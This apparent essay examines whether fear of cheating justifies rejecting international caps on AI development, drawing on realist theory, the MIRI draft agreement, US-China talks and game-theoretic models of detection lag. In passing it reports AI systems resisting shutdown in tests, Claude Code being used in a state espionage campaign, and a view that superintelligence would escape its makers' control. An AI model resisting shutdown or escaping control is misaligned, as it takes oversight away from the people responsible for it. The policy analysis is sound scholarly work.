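# Fear of cheating as a realist objection to limits on AI development

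## The objection and its premises

An AI limit is an international agreement that caps or bans some AI development, for instance by forbidding the training of models above a set size. No such agreement is in force. Researchers have drafted texts for one, and the United States and China opened government talks on AI in 2026, though about much less than a cap. One objection to any AI limit, drawn from long experience with arms control, is that a state might cheat, meaning that it breaks the agreement in secret while claiming to keep it. The state that keeps to the limit (the compliant party) would then have given up work that might have protected it and received nothing in return.

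Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make the objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026). Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that "Beijing intends to cheat": Chinese leaders expect American law to enforce a treaty inside the United States, and they will make sure nobody enforces it inside China. The second is that China trails in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products, and in the hardware that runs them. A slowdown that binds everyone else while China speeds up would therefore favour China.

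They also think that nobody could check compliance. An arms inspector can count missiles, but would see no change in an AI model that produced legal briefs, phishing emails and protein designs on the same day. On this account, states compete over computing time, models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg hold that none of these is easy to inspect or cap. They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it. They advise the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea every input to AI that it can, and to go as fast as possible itself.

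That advice is in tension with the claim about inspection. Export controls on chips work only if someone can track the chips, and Dodge and Hochberg want the controls to reach even chips already sold. They report that today's controls are leaky. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. But Dodge and Hochberg blame the leaks on lax enforcement and think good policy could preserve the Western hold on these inputs for closer to ten years than five. If that is right, hardware is at least partly traceable. Their point still has some force because leaky export controls only reduce the American lead, while a leaky treaty would eliminate it and also hold American developers still.

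Their evidence of an intention to cheat comes mostly from conduct in other fields. They cite China's record on trade agreements and a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. Such espionage breaks no arms agreement, so it is evidence of hostility but only weak evidence of cheating. They also cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. They do not estimate how fast a cheater could pull ahead or how long a breach would stay secret.

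### Realism, anarchy and the five premises

Realism is a family of theories in which states are the main actors in world politics and put their own security and power first, because nobody else will look after them. Realists attribute this to anarchy, which here means the absence of a government above states, rather than chaos. Courts and police can enforce a contract against a company, but a state that breaks a treaty faces only what the other parties are willing and able to do, which may be nothing. Realists conclude that a careful government judges a treaty partly by how well off that government would be if the other side broke it. Many also worry about relative gains, meaning what one state gains from a deal compared with its rival.

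Dodge and Hochberg reason like realists, though they do not call themselves realists in the article. They rely on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that meaningful arms control between real adversaries is politically impossible. They depart from realism by attributing the difference between Washington and Beijing to the rule of law at home, whereas anarchy affects all states alike and so gives both governments equal reason to cheat.

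In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) supports an agreement but applies the objection to both countries. Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. She argues that if American companies slow down and China does not, Washington may lose its advantage in the most consequential technology of the century, and that if Beijing restrains its developers while believing that American ones are advancing in secret, it has every reason to defect. Restraint is rational only for a state that has enough confidence in the other's restraint. The fear of cheating therefore applies to both sides and does not depend on distrust of China in particular.

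Stripped of its particular villains, the objection rests on five premises:

1. No authority above states enforces agreements between them.
2. A state can hide a breach of an AI limit.
3. A hidden breach yields a large advantage before anyone finds it.
4. Once the breach comes to light, the compliant party can neither recover the lost ground nor punish the cheater in time.
5. Some states will cheat, or will fail to stop their firms from cheating, while others obey.

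The conclusion is that an AI limit can leave the compliant party worse off than no limit at all.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it supports the objection less than it seems to, because it holds for every treaty ever signed, including those that states have kept. The objection depends mainly on the other four premises, two of which are about time. The detection lag is the period between the start of a breach and its discovery. The breakout time is how long a cheater needs to get from the permitted level to a capability that changes the balance of power. If a secret effort needs two years to break out, the other side discovers it after nine months, and an effective response takes another six, the cheater has taken a large risk and is stopped nine months short of its goal. If the breakout time is six months and the detection lag is still nine, the cheater reaches its goal three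 months before anyone notices. The second premise is true in both cases, since the breach stays hidden for nine months in each, but the objection succeeds only when the breakout time is six months.

A state may not need to hide its cheating. In Dodge and Hochberg's account of Versailles, the other powers knew of the German violations but lacked the will to act. That failure falls under the fourth premise, and better inspectors would not have fixed it.

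The conclusion also depends on how dangerous it would be to have no limit. Dodge and Hochberg recommend speed, even though they grant that AI systems have begun to resist being switched off in some tests and that controlling the spread of the most advanced capability matters a great deal. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race carries a substantial chance of killing everyone may accept a real risk of being cheated to avoid it. Wagman argues roughly this. She concedes that verification, or checking whether others keep an agreement, cannot be perfect. She asks instead that cheating be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that parties do better by complying. She in effect disputes how far the second and fourth premises hold. Settling that dispute requires specifying how detectable and how damaging cheating would be, which depends on what a cheater would have to hide.

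### What goes into an AI model

A current AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts bit by bit until the model does well on its training data. The largest models have hundreds of billions of these numbers or more. The adjustment process is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs.

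Chips are the physical ingredient, and frontier models need thousands of specialised, expensive ones. A common unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At its rated peak, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Sixteen H100s running at half that rate would finish a training run of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would take them about four years.

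Algorithms are the methods by which the chips turn data into a model. Better methods give the same capability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Because these methods exist as ideas and code, they can spread when people change jobs or files are copied. The model learns from data, which includes text, images, program code and, increasingly, the output of other models. Dodge and Hochberg think it almost certain that the Chinese company DeepSeek used output from Western models to train R1, which it released in January 2025 and which reportedly cost under six million dollars to train. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it.

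Some of these ingredients are much harder for a would-be cheater to hide than others. A building full of chips draws power and has a supply chain, whereas a new training method may be short enough to send in an email.

### The MIRI draft as an example of an AI limit

The objection is easier to test against an actual text. The most detailed candidate is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) sets out the draft. It aims to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead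 the coalition and form its first Executive Council. For present purposes, the draft has four parts.

The first caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The cap is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not repeat even that run.

The second part tracks chips. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. To find undeclared chips, states would combine supply-chain records, power consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Scher and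 colleagues reject relying on voluntary declaration for a reason similar to Dodge and Hochberg's, because each of the two powers will assume that the other is hiding chips.

The third part restricts research, which Scher and colleagues present as regrettable but necessary. If algorithms keep improving, a given capability will require less computation, and a fixed cap on training will become less effective. The draft would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering could be used to monitor them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

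The fourth part is enforcement. Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would hold back states outside the agreement. If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means. The draft creates no world police, so the first premise still holds, and enforcement depends on what the members choose to do.

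Scher and colleagues anticipate the objection. They list covert state-backed efforts by members as one way the agreement might fail, and they imagine leaders having to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also concede that keeping chips may make breakout too quick. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can continue to use existing AI, and Scher and colleagues say they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would suffice. Their optimism, like Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism, is a judgement about the third and fourth premises.

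The objection rests on a disputed premise about what a successful cheater would gain. Dodge and Hochberg treat advanced AI as power that its owner can use. Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape its makers' control, so a successful cheater would destroy itself along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat, but it would also have more to fear from a rival that did not believe it.

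### The talks between the United States and China

Actual diplomacy is far from any of this. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two official wordings, which are nearly identical. It was unclear what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and what each side would have to tell the other.

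BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how that would work in practice. The announced terms include no cap on training and no verification. The incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report about itself,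 and a government with a covert project would not report it.

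## Fear of cheating and concern over relative gains

A government might stay out of an AI limit because it fears cheating, for example if it suspects its rival of planning a covert project. Even if it trusted the rival completely, it might stay out from concern over relative gains, because the rival would benefit more if both sides kept the deal.

Suppose two equally rich states sign a trade agreement, both honour it, and it makes the first 2 per cent richer and the second 6 per cent richer. Both have gained in absolute terms, but the first is now weaker relative to the second. If the second is a potential enemy, the first may care more about its relative loss than about the extra income. Better inspections could reassure a government that fears cheating, but they would not address this concern over unequal gains.

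### What institutionalists and realists disagreed about

The distinction comes from a dispute among political scientists in the 1980s and 1990s. Institutionalists, also known as neoliberals, accept the realist picture of self-interested states under anarchy, but they think international institutions, meaning rules between states and the bodies that administer them, can still bring such states to cooperate. One of their central texts is *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane. In the typical institutionalist case, both states would gain from a deal, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other kept it. Cheating is then the main obstacle to cooperation, and institutions are a remedy.

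Institutions address the fear of cheating by bringing the same states together repeatedly, so that a cheater puts its future deals at risk. They link issues, so that a state can answer a breach of an arms agreement with a trade penalty. They supply information, which makes cheating more likely to be detected and gives the victim time to protect itself. They also make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor.

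Institutionalists mostly applied this reasoning to economic and environmental affairs. Charles Lipson, himself an institutionalist, had argued in 1984 that military agreements are harder because betrayal can be swift and decisive. A country whose trading partner cheats loses some exports and can raise its own tariffs the following year, but one that loses a war to a secret weapon may have no chance to retaliate.

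Joseph Grieco (1988) replied for the realists in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, arguing that the institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. They had treated it as a problem of enforcing promises, but a state with no government above it also has to consider what a partner might later do with its share of the gains. In a passage that the political scientist Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that the fundamental goal of states is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state will therefore decline an arrangement, leave it or limit its participation if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even when this means giving up large absolute gains. Keohane later admitted that he had made a "major mistake" in giving too little weight to how states divide the gains.

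In 1994 another realist, John Mearsheimer, listed both worries as barriers to cooperation. He argued that preventing cheating would not remove concern over relative gains, because a state that gained more than another could still turn the difference into a military advantage and use it to coerce or attack.

Mearsheimer also cited three studies in which states worried about relative gains and hardly at all about cheating. Stephen Krasner found that governments trying to cooperate in international communications were remarkably unconcerned about cheating but deeply worried about who gained more. Grieco found something similar in American and European agreements on trade barriers other than tariffs. Michael Mastanduno found that concern over relative gains also shaped American policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

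These studies are good evidence that a state can have one of the two worries without the other. They are weaker evidence for the military explanation, because the countries were allies with little reason to fear attack from one another. Mearsheimer accepted this and pointed to other possible motives, such as the belief that a government makes its country richer by helping its own firms beat foreign ones. The studies also do not show that cheating would matter as little in an arms agreement, where a breach could threaten a state's survival.

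The institutionalists Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, called the question of relative gains muddled and the divide between security and economic issues illusory. They concluded only that institutions sometimes matter and that scholars should find out when.

By the end of the 1990s the dispute had narrowed. According to Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, the two camps disagree about whether conflict is unnecessary given that states seek security, what it would take to increase cooperation, and how much institutions can contribute, but not about how much conflict there is. Fear of cheating can produce unnecessary conflict in this sense, since both states may want the deal and lose it only because neither can reassure the other. Concern over relative gains may reflect a conflict that no reassurance can remove. If two states care only about their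 relative position, whatever one gains the other loses, and they have nothing to bargain over.

Given this history, the objection to AI limits is less distinctively realist than it seems, because institutionalists also put cheating at the centre of their theory. Realists add an explanation of why a state might find it intolerable to be cheated, which is that the cheater could use its gain against the victim.

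### Supposing that verification were perfect

One way to tell the two worries apart is to ask whether a government that refuses an AI limit would sign it if verification were perfect, so that every party learned of any breach as soon as it began. A government that would then sign is afraid of cheating, while one that would still refuse is concerned about relative gains.

A test that distinguishes fear of cheating from concern over relative gains has to assume that any breach would be discovered promptly and met with a prompt and effective response. A government that expected other states to tolerate a known breach, as they tolerated German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, would refuse an AI limit even with perfect verification, and its reason would still be fear of cheating.

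A government might also refuse because the limit would make it worse off regardless of any rival, for example if it values the medicines and economic growth it would give up more than the added safety. The test therefore works only for an agreement that would benefit the government in absolute terms. Even then, a refusal shows only that concern over relative gains is enough to keep the government out, and the government may also fear cheating.

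The mutual suspicion that Wagman describes would mostly disappear under perfect verification, because each government could see that the other had stopped.

### Three AI limits under the test

Concern over relative gains may remain, depending on the terms of the agreement. Suppose the largest American training run so far took 10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese one 10^26.

One possible agreement would forbid each country to exceed its own largest training run to date. If it also restricted research on better algorithms, it would freeze the American lead at roughly its present size. With perfect verification, the United States would have little to fear from these terms, but China might well refuse them because it could never legally catch up.

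States preoccupied with relative power could accept or reject a freeze, depending on what they compare it with. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, states that look only at relative capabilities will agree only to changes that keep their existing relative position. A freeze meets that condition, since it would leave Beijing no further behind than it is today. But if Beijing expected to draw level in the future, a freeze would take away its chance to catch up.

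The same problem arises over territory. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) discusses the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after 1962. India still accepted a relative loss when measured against the land it wanted.

Washington could also object to a freeze if it expected its lead to grow. Because one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss, both governments can see the same freeze as a relative loss only if each expects to outpace the other without it. Better evidence about how fast each country was advancing might resolve these conflicting forecasts, but inspections for breaches would not.

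Suppose instead that the agreement capped everyone's training runs at 10^27 FLOP. American developers could not go beyond their current scale, while Chinese developers could train with ten times as much compute as in their largest run so far. The gap in training runs could close without anyone cheating. If Washington refused these terms even with perfect verification, it would be acting out of concern over relative gains. Beijing would have good reason to sign if it also valued the absolute benefits.

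The third possibility is an equal ban on both, such as the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which would prevent either country from training anything close to its best existing model. A country with better existing models and more chips to run them on would still keep those advantages, and a country that had expected to win the race would be giving up more. But if both governments believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that the forbidden systems would probably destroy their makers along with everyone else, their shared gain from the ban would be enormous and the differences between them would look small. Both might then sign if verification were perfect, so the main obstacle left would be fear of cheating.

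An equal ban can make that fear worse. If the ban also retired existing models, a covert project would only have to recover an earlier capability to be the only one with it. Nuclear disarmament has the same difficulty, because a few hidden warheads matter far more against a rival with none than against a rival with thousands. A side may therefore gain the most from cheating under the terms that treat both sides most equally.

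### How a relative gain becomes dangerous

The nuclear example shows how the two worries are connected. A state that secretly cheats on an arms agreement makes a relative gain that the other side neither agreed to nor knows about. This breach is dangerous if the cheater can use the gain against the other side. If it can't, the compliant state loses whatever it gave up but is no less secure. A gain that the agreement allows can be just as dangerous, but the other side could foresee it when it signed.

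*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) uses a game-theoretic model to examine when a relative gain becomes dangerous in this way. Earlier writers had usually traced the dispute between institutionalists and realists to their assumptions about what states want. Institutionalists assumed that states pursue absolute gains, and realists assumed that they pursue relative ones. Powell instead explains the difference by the constraints that states face. States in the model want only to maximize their own absolute gains, but they may be able to use force against one another, and a state that has fallen behind is more likely to lose.

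Whether states cooperate then depends on how much damage a war would do. If the damage would be severe, a state that has moved ahead still has no reason to attack, so the state behind it can accept an unequal deal, much as institutionalists expect. If the damage would be slight, falling a little behind today can lead to defeat later. States then refuse deals that would have made them richer, as realists expect, although their preferences have not changed. Many of the differences between the two theories thus appear as special cases of one model.

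A calculation much simpler than Powell's shows the mechanism. Two equally strong states each hold half of something worth 1. Either can start a war in which the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each of them an amount *c*. At first each has an even chance of winning. Then one of them comes out of an agreement with a relative gain of *g*, and each unit of that gain adds *k* to its probability of victory. Its expected payoff from attacking is

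½ + *kg* − *c*,

while peace gives it ½. Attack pays only if *kg* is greater than *c*, or in other words if the relative gain is larger than *c*/*k*.

Suppose that the gain raises the state's chance of victory from 50 to 60 percent. If war costs 0.3, attacking yields 0.3 and the state is better off at peace. If war costs only 0.05, attacking yields 0.55 and the state is better off attacking. A larger gain can have the same effect as a lower cost of war. If war costs 0.3 but the gain adds 40 percentage points, attacking yields 0.6. The stronger state can also profit without fighting by demanding concessions, but the demand is credible only if attacking would leave it better off than peace, so the same threshold applies.

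The calculation is the same whether *g* came from generous terms or from a breach. It also implies that an AI limit need not divide its benefits exactly equally or catch every violation immediately, as long as it keeps any relative gain too small to be useful for war or coercion. If one side cheats, the other must find the breach and respond before the gain becomes that large.

The cost of war between nuclear powers is extremely high as long as each can retaliate, so an ordinary lead in AI might never reach the threshold. The exception would be a lead that itself lowered the cost of war, for example by helping its owner destroy the other side's missiles before launch. Fear of cheating has the strongest basis in this case, because the AI advance would both raise *g* and lower *c*.

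Mearsheimer doubted that Powell's model leaves much room for cooperation. He argued that conditions strongly favouring the defender are uncommon and that it is very hard to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He added that Powell gives no historical examples. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that makes attack too damaging to the attacker, yet the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely throughout the Cold War and cared a great deal about relative gains. AI makes it even harder to tell defence from attack, because a model that finds software flaws can help someone repair or exploit them.

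The objection is fair, but rivals reached arms control agreements during the Cold War despite intense competition. Mearsheimer himself cited these agreements as evidence that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy concerns about cheating.

The trade studies show another limit of Powell's model, since governments cared about relative gains even among allies, when nobody was thinking of war. A country that fell behind in AI could lose markets and influence even if no rival would find it worthwhile to attack. When war would be very damaging, a government therefore has less security reason to refuse an unequal AI limit, but it still has a commercial reason.

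States also worry less about a rival's gains when there are many roughly equal powers, because a state that falls behind one can look for allies among the others. This option is more limited at the frontier of AI, where the United States and China are the two main competitors.

### The two strands in Dodge and Hochberg's case

Perfect verification with a prompt response would answer Dodge and Hochberg's objection that China intends to cheat. It would also answer their related complaint that past treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons covered, while a violator went on learning. A violator who was stopped immediately would learn very little.

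Their claim that China would benefit because it is behind could hold even with perfect verification, but only under some terms. Under a single ceiling for both countries, China could keep advancing while the United States stood still. A freeze would instead preserve the American lead and give Beijing the stronger reason to refuse. The claim is about relative gains if the agreement allowed China to speed up while others slowed down, and about cheating if the agreement forbade this.

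They also describe a way for China to gain ground without breaking any rule. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which they expect to spread technology to China and its allies while regulation delays the leading country. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 for sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. This is a serious objection to any agreement that shares technology, but a much weaker one to an agreement that only limits AI development, since that need not involve sharing any.

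Dodge and Hochberg's broadest claim is that China will take part only to the extent that its leaders expect a comparative advantage. Taken literally, this would mean that Washington should reject any agreement Beijing was willing to sign, whatever the terms and however good the inspections, unless Beijing had misjudged its interests. But states can also have reason to sign because they want to avoid a common disaster, even if they gain no advantage over each other. The Open University notes that many realists do not think states consider only relative capabilities, though they expect states to care more about them when facing a powerful and hostile rival. The United States and China fit that description, so relative gains would matter a great deal in any negotiation between them.

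Concern that China would cheat calls for better tracking of chips, inspections, and plans for a quick response. If the concern is instead that China would gain more under the rules, negotiators could change the rules by setting separate ceilings for the two countries or having the ceiling take effect at different times. They could also use side payments, meaning compensation in another area for the party that gains less. If a freeze favoured the United States, for instance, Washington might offer China trade concessions.

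The best side payments for settling the dispute over relative gains are those with a low *k* in the calculation above, which make the recipient better off without adding much to its military power. Access to medicines that AI has helped to develop would qualify. Advanced chips would be a poor choice because they would add to the recipient's power and make cheating easier by giving it more equipment for a covert project.

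## When the risk of being cheated makes refusal rational

A government may be content with how an AI limit divides the gains and still refuse it, because its rival might cheat. How likely cheating has to be before refusal makes sense depends on what the possible outcomes are worth. Game theorists label the outcomes for one state with four letters:

- *T* (temptation): it cheats while the other side complies.
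- *R* (reward): both sides comply.
- *P* (punishment): there is no limit, and both develop AI as they like.
- *S* (sucker's payoff): it complies while the other side cheats.

An agreement is worthwhile only if *R* is better than *P*, and the objection assumes that *S* is the worst outcome. These two conditions leave open whether a state would rather cheat successfully or see both sides comply.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

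If *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because it gets *T* instead of *R* if the other complies and *P* instead of *S* if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and get *P*, although both would have preferred *R*.

If *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*, they are in a stag hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes the story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a meal he likes less, and the others get nothing. Since every hunter likes stag best, the only reason to leave is the fear that someone else will, but that fear can be enough. Another hunter might misunderstand the situation, lose control when he sees a rabbit, or suspect that a third will leave. Anyone who voices such doubts makes the others more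 likely to leave.

Jervis also found a government ranking its options in this way. According to a 1903 British army memorandum on building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, Britain would gain if it built alone, would be much worse off if only Russia built, and would be no worse off than before if both did. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build, and Jervis notes that this strongly biased the analysis.

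### How much trust a stag hunt requires

Suppose that two states have signed an AI limit and must each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. One of them thinks that the other will comply with probability *p*. It expects *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* if it complies and *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P* if it ignores the limit. Complying is better if *p* exceeds

*p\** = (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

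Here *P* − *S* is the extra harm a state suffers by complying if its rival cheats, and *R* − *T* is the extra benefit it gets by complying if its rival complies too. The more the harm outweighs the benefit, the more trust the state needs.

With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, a government should comply only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. If being cheated is a catastrophe, with *S* = −10, it needs to be about 92 per cent sure. A government that puts its rival's chance of complying at 80 per cent should therefore comply in the first case but not in the second, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

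Jervis thinks the harm from being exploited contributes more than anything else to this kind of conflict. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was partly about how much harm a Soviet lead would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive one, while advocates thought it would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

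In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will comply, and a rival that reasons the same way will cheat too. If an AI limit were a single choice of this kind, the realist objection would succeed.

### What a detection lag does to the incentive to cheat

An AI limit would run for years, however, so a cheater could lose the benefits of future cooperation. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) names three circumstances that explain when states cooperate: how much the future matters to them, the payoffs, and the number of players.

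Suppose that a breach comes to light after *k* periods and that the agreement then ends for good. The cheater receives *T* in each of the first *k* periods and *P* in every period after that. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff next period. If δ is 0.9, a payoff loses a tenth of its value for every period of delay. Of the total weight that a state gives to the present and future, a share of 1 − δ^*k* falls before discovery and δ^*k* after it. Cheating is thus worth (1 − δ^*k*)*T* + δ^*k* *P* per period on average, and complying is worth *R*. Cheating does not pay if

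δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what the cheater gains per period while undetected, and the denominator is how far its payoff drops once it is discovered. The bigger the gain relative to the drop, the sooner the cheating has to be discovered.

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is one half. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, a detection lag of up to six periods is tolerable. If *T* rises to 20, the right-hand side is about 0.895 and the longest tolerable lag falls to one period. How detectable cheating must be to meet Wagman's requirement therefore depends on how much a cheater gains before being detected.

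The length of a period also matters. If δ = 0.9 describes how a government values next year relative to this year, six periods are six years. But governments that expect AI to change the balance of power within a couple of years may discount by a tenth every month, which makes six periods only six months. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship won't last, and rapid progress in AI increases both.

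In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a game between two countries that agree to pause frontier AI and pay for monitoring that may or may not find a secret advance before it succeeds. If the monitoring finds it in time, the other country resumes development and both are back in the race. In the notation used here, his illustrative payoffs are *T* = 3.2, *R* = 2.5, *P* = 1.0 and *S* = 0.6. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*), the same fraction as before, which is about 32 per cent with these payoffs.

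That requirement is surprisingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring at this level protects the compliant party only if its rival has roughly the payoffs Gan assumes and acts on them. A government that wanted protection even from a reckless rival would need much more monitoring. Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than *R* − *P*, its gain from having the agreement. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values behind them.

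### How likely cheating must be before staying out is better

A rival with no rational motive to cheat may still do so, because it has misjudged its chances or wants something that the payoffs leave out. Let *q* be the probability that it cheats from the start. A state that stays out gets *P*. A state that joins and complies gets *R* if its rival is honest. If not, it gets *S* until it discovers the breach and *P* afterwards, which averages (1 − δ^*k*)*S* + δ^*k* *P* per period. Joining is worthwhile if

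*q* ≤ (*R* − *P*) / ((*R* − *P*) + (1 − δ^*k*)(*P* − *S*)).

The benefit of an honest agreement is *R* − *P*. This is weighed against the harm of being cheated, *P* − *S*, which counts only until the cheating is discovered.

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = −10 and δ = 0.9, if cheating takes six periods to detect, joining is worthwhile as long as the chance of cheating is no more than about 28 per cent. If detection takes one period, the limit rises to about 65 per cent. A government could then reasonably join even if it thought its rival would probably cheat, because it would suffer the loss for only one period. If cheating were never detected, the limit would be about 15 per cent.

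The formula also makes sense of Lipson's contrast between trade and security. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), he blames the fragility of military agreements on the difficulty of monitoring and the speed and gravity of the losses. In the formula, difficult monitoring means a long lag, and swift, grave losses mean a low *S*. Suppose that being cheated on a trade deal does little harm, so that *S* = 0 with everything else unchanged. Even with a lag of six periods, joining is worthwhile up to an 81 per cent chance of cheating. If the losses from being cheated on an AI limit were like those in military agreements, the institutions that support trade would not be enough.

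Danger from AI itself, by contrast, raises the chance of cheating that a state can rationally accept. Suppose an unrestrained race is worse than assumed, so that *P* falls from 1 to −1, and a rival's secret project is equally dangerous to bystanders, so that *S* falls from −10 to −12. At a lag of six periods, the acceptable chance of cheating rises from 28 to 44 per cent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns compliance checks built into AI chips, argues both that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead and that the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a state loses by abandoning it.

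The two conditions for repeated play concern different governments. *T* affects only whether the potential cheater gains by cheating, while the potential victim's decision to join depends on *S*. Making states harder to hurt would therefore help the compliant party, but it would not make its rival less likely to cheat unless it also reduced what the rival could gain. Faster detection helps meet both conditions.

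### Permanent losses and false alarms

These calculations assume that discovery puts both states back where they would have been without an agreement. If the cheater has already gained a permanent advantage, the compliant party goes on receiving something like *S* even after discovery. The highest chance of cheating it can accept then falls to 15 per cent, the same as if the breach were never discovered. The calculations also leave out any penalty beyond the end of the agreement. Such a penalty would make cheating less attractive.

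They also assume that inspectors never accuse an honest state. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that a false alarm ends the agreement. With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and δ = 0.9, the total benefit of a deal between two honest states falls from 20 to about 14. Inspectors could shorten the detection lag by acting on weaker evidence, but they would raise more false alarms. The best rule is therefore probably not the one that catches cheaters soonest. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races, lists imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the things that complicate efforts to reduce arms competition.

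### Kydd on trust and Glaser on self-help

A government may also not know which game it is playing, because it cannot see whether its rival prefers *R* or *T*. Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust around this uncertainty. He defines trusting a state as believing that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trust in this sense has no role in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other would like to exploit it and only fear of retaliation keeps either from cheating.

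In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000), states can build trust by taking risks that an untrustworthy state would not take. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a version with two successive deals, the second more important than the first. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both comply, 1 if it cheats alone, 0 if both cheat and −1 if the other cheats alone. An untrustworthy state gets 2 if it cheats alone and 1 if both comply, and its other payoffs are the same.

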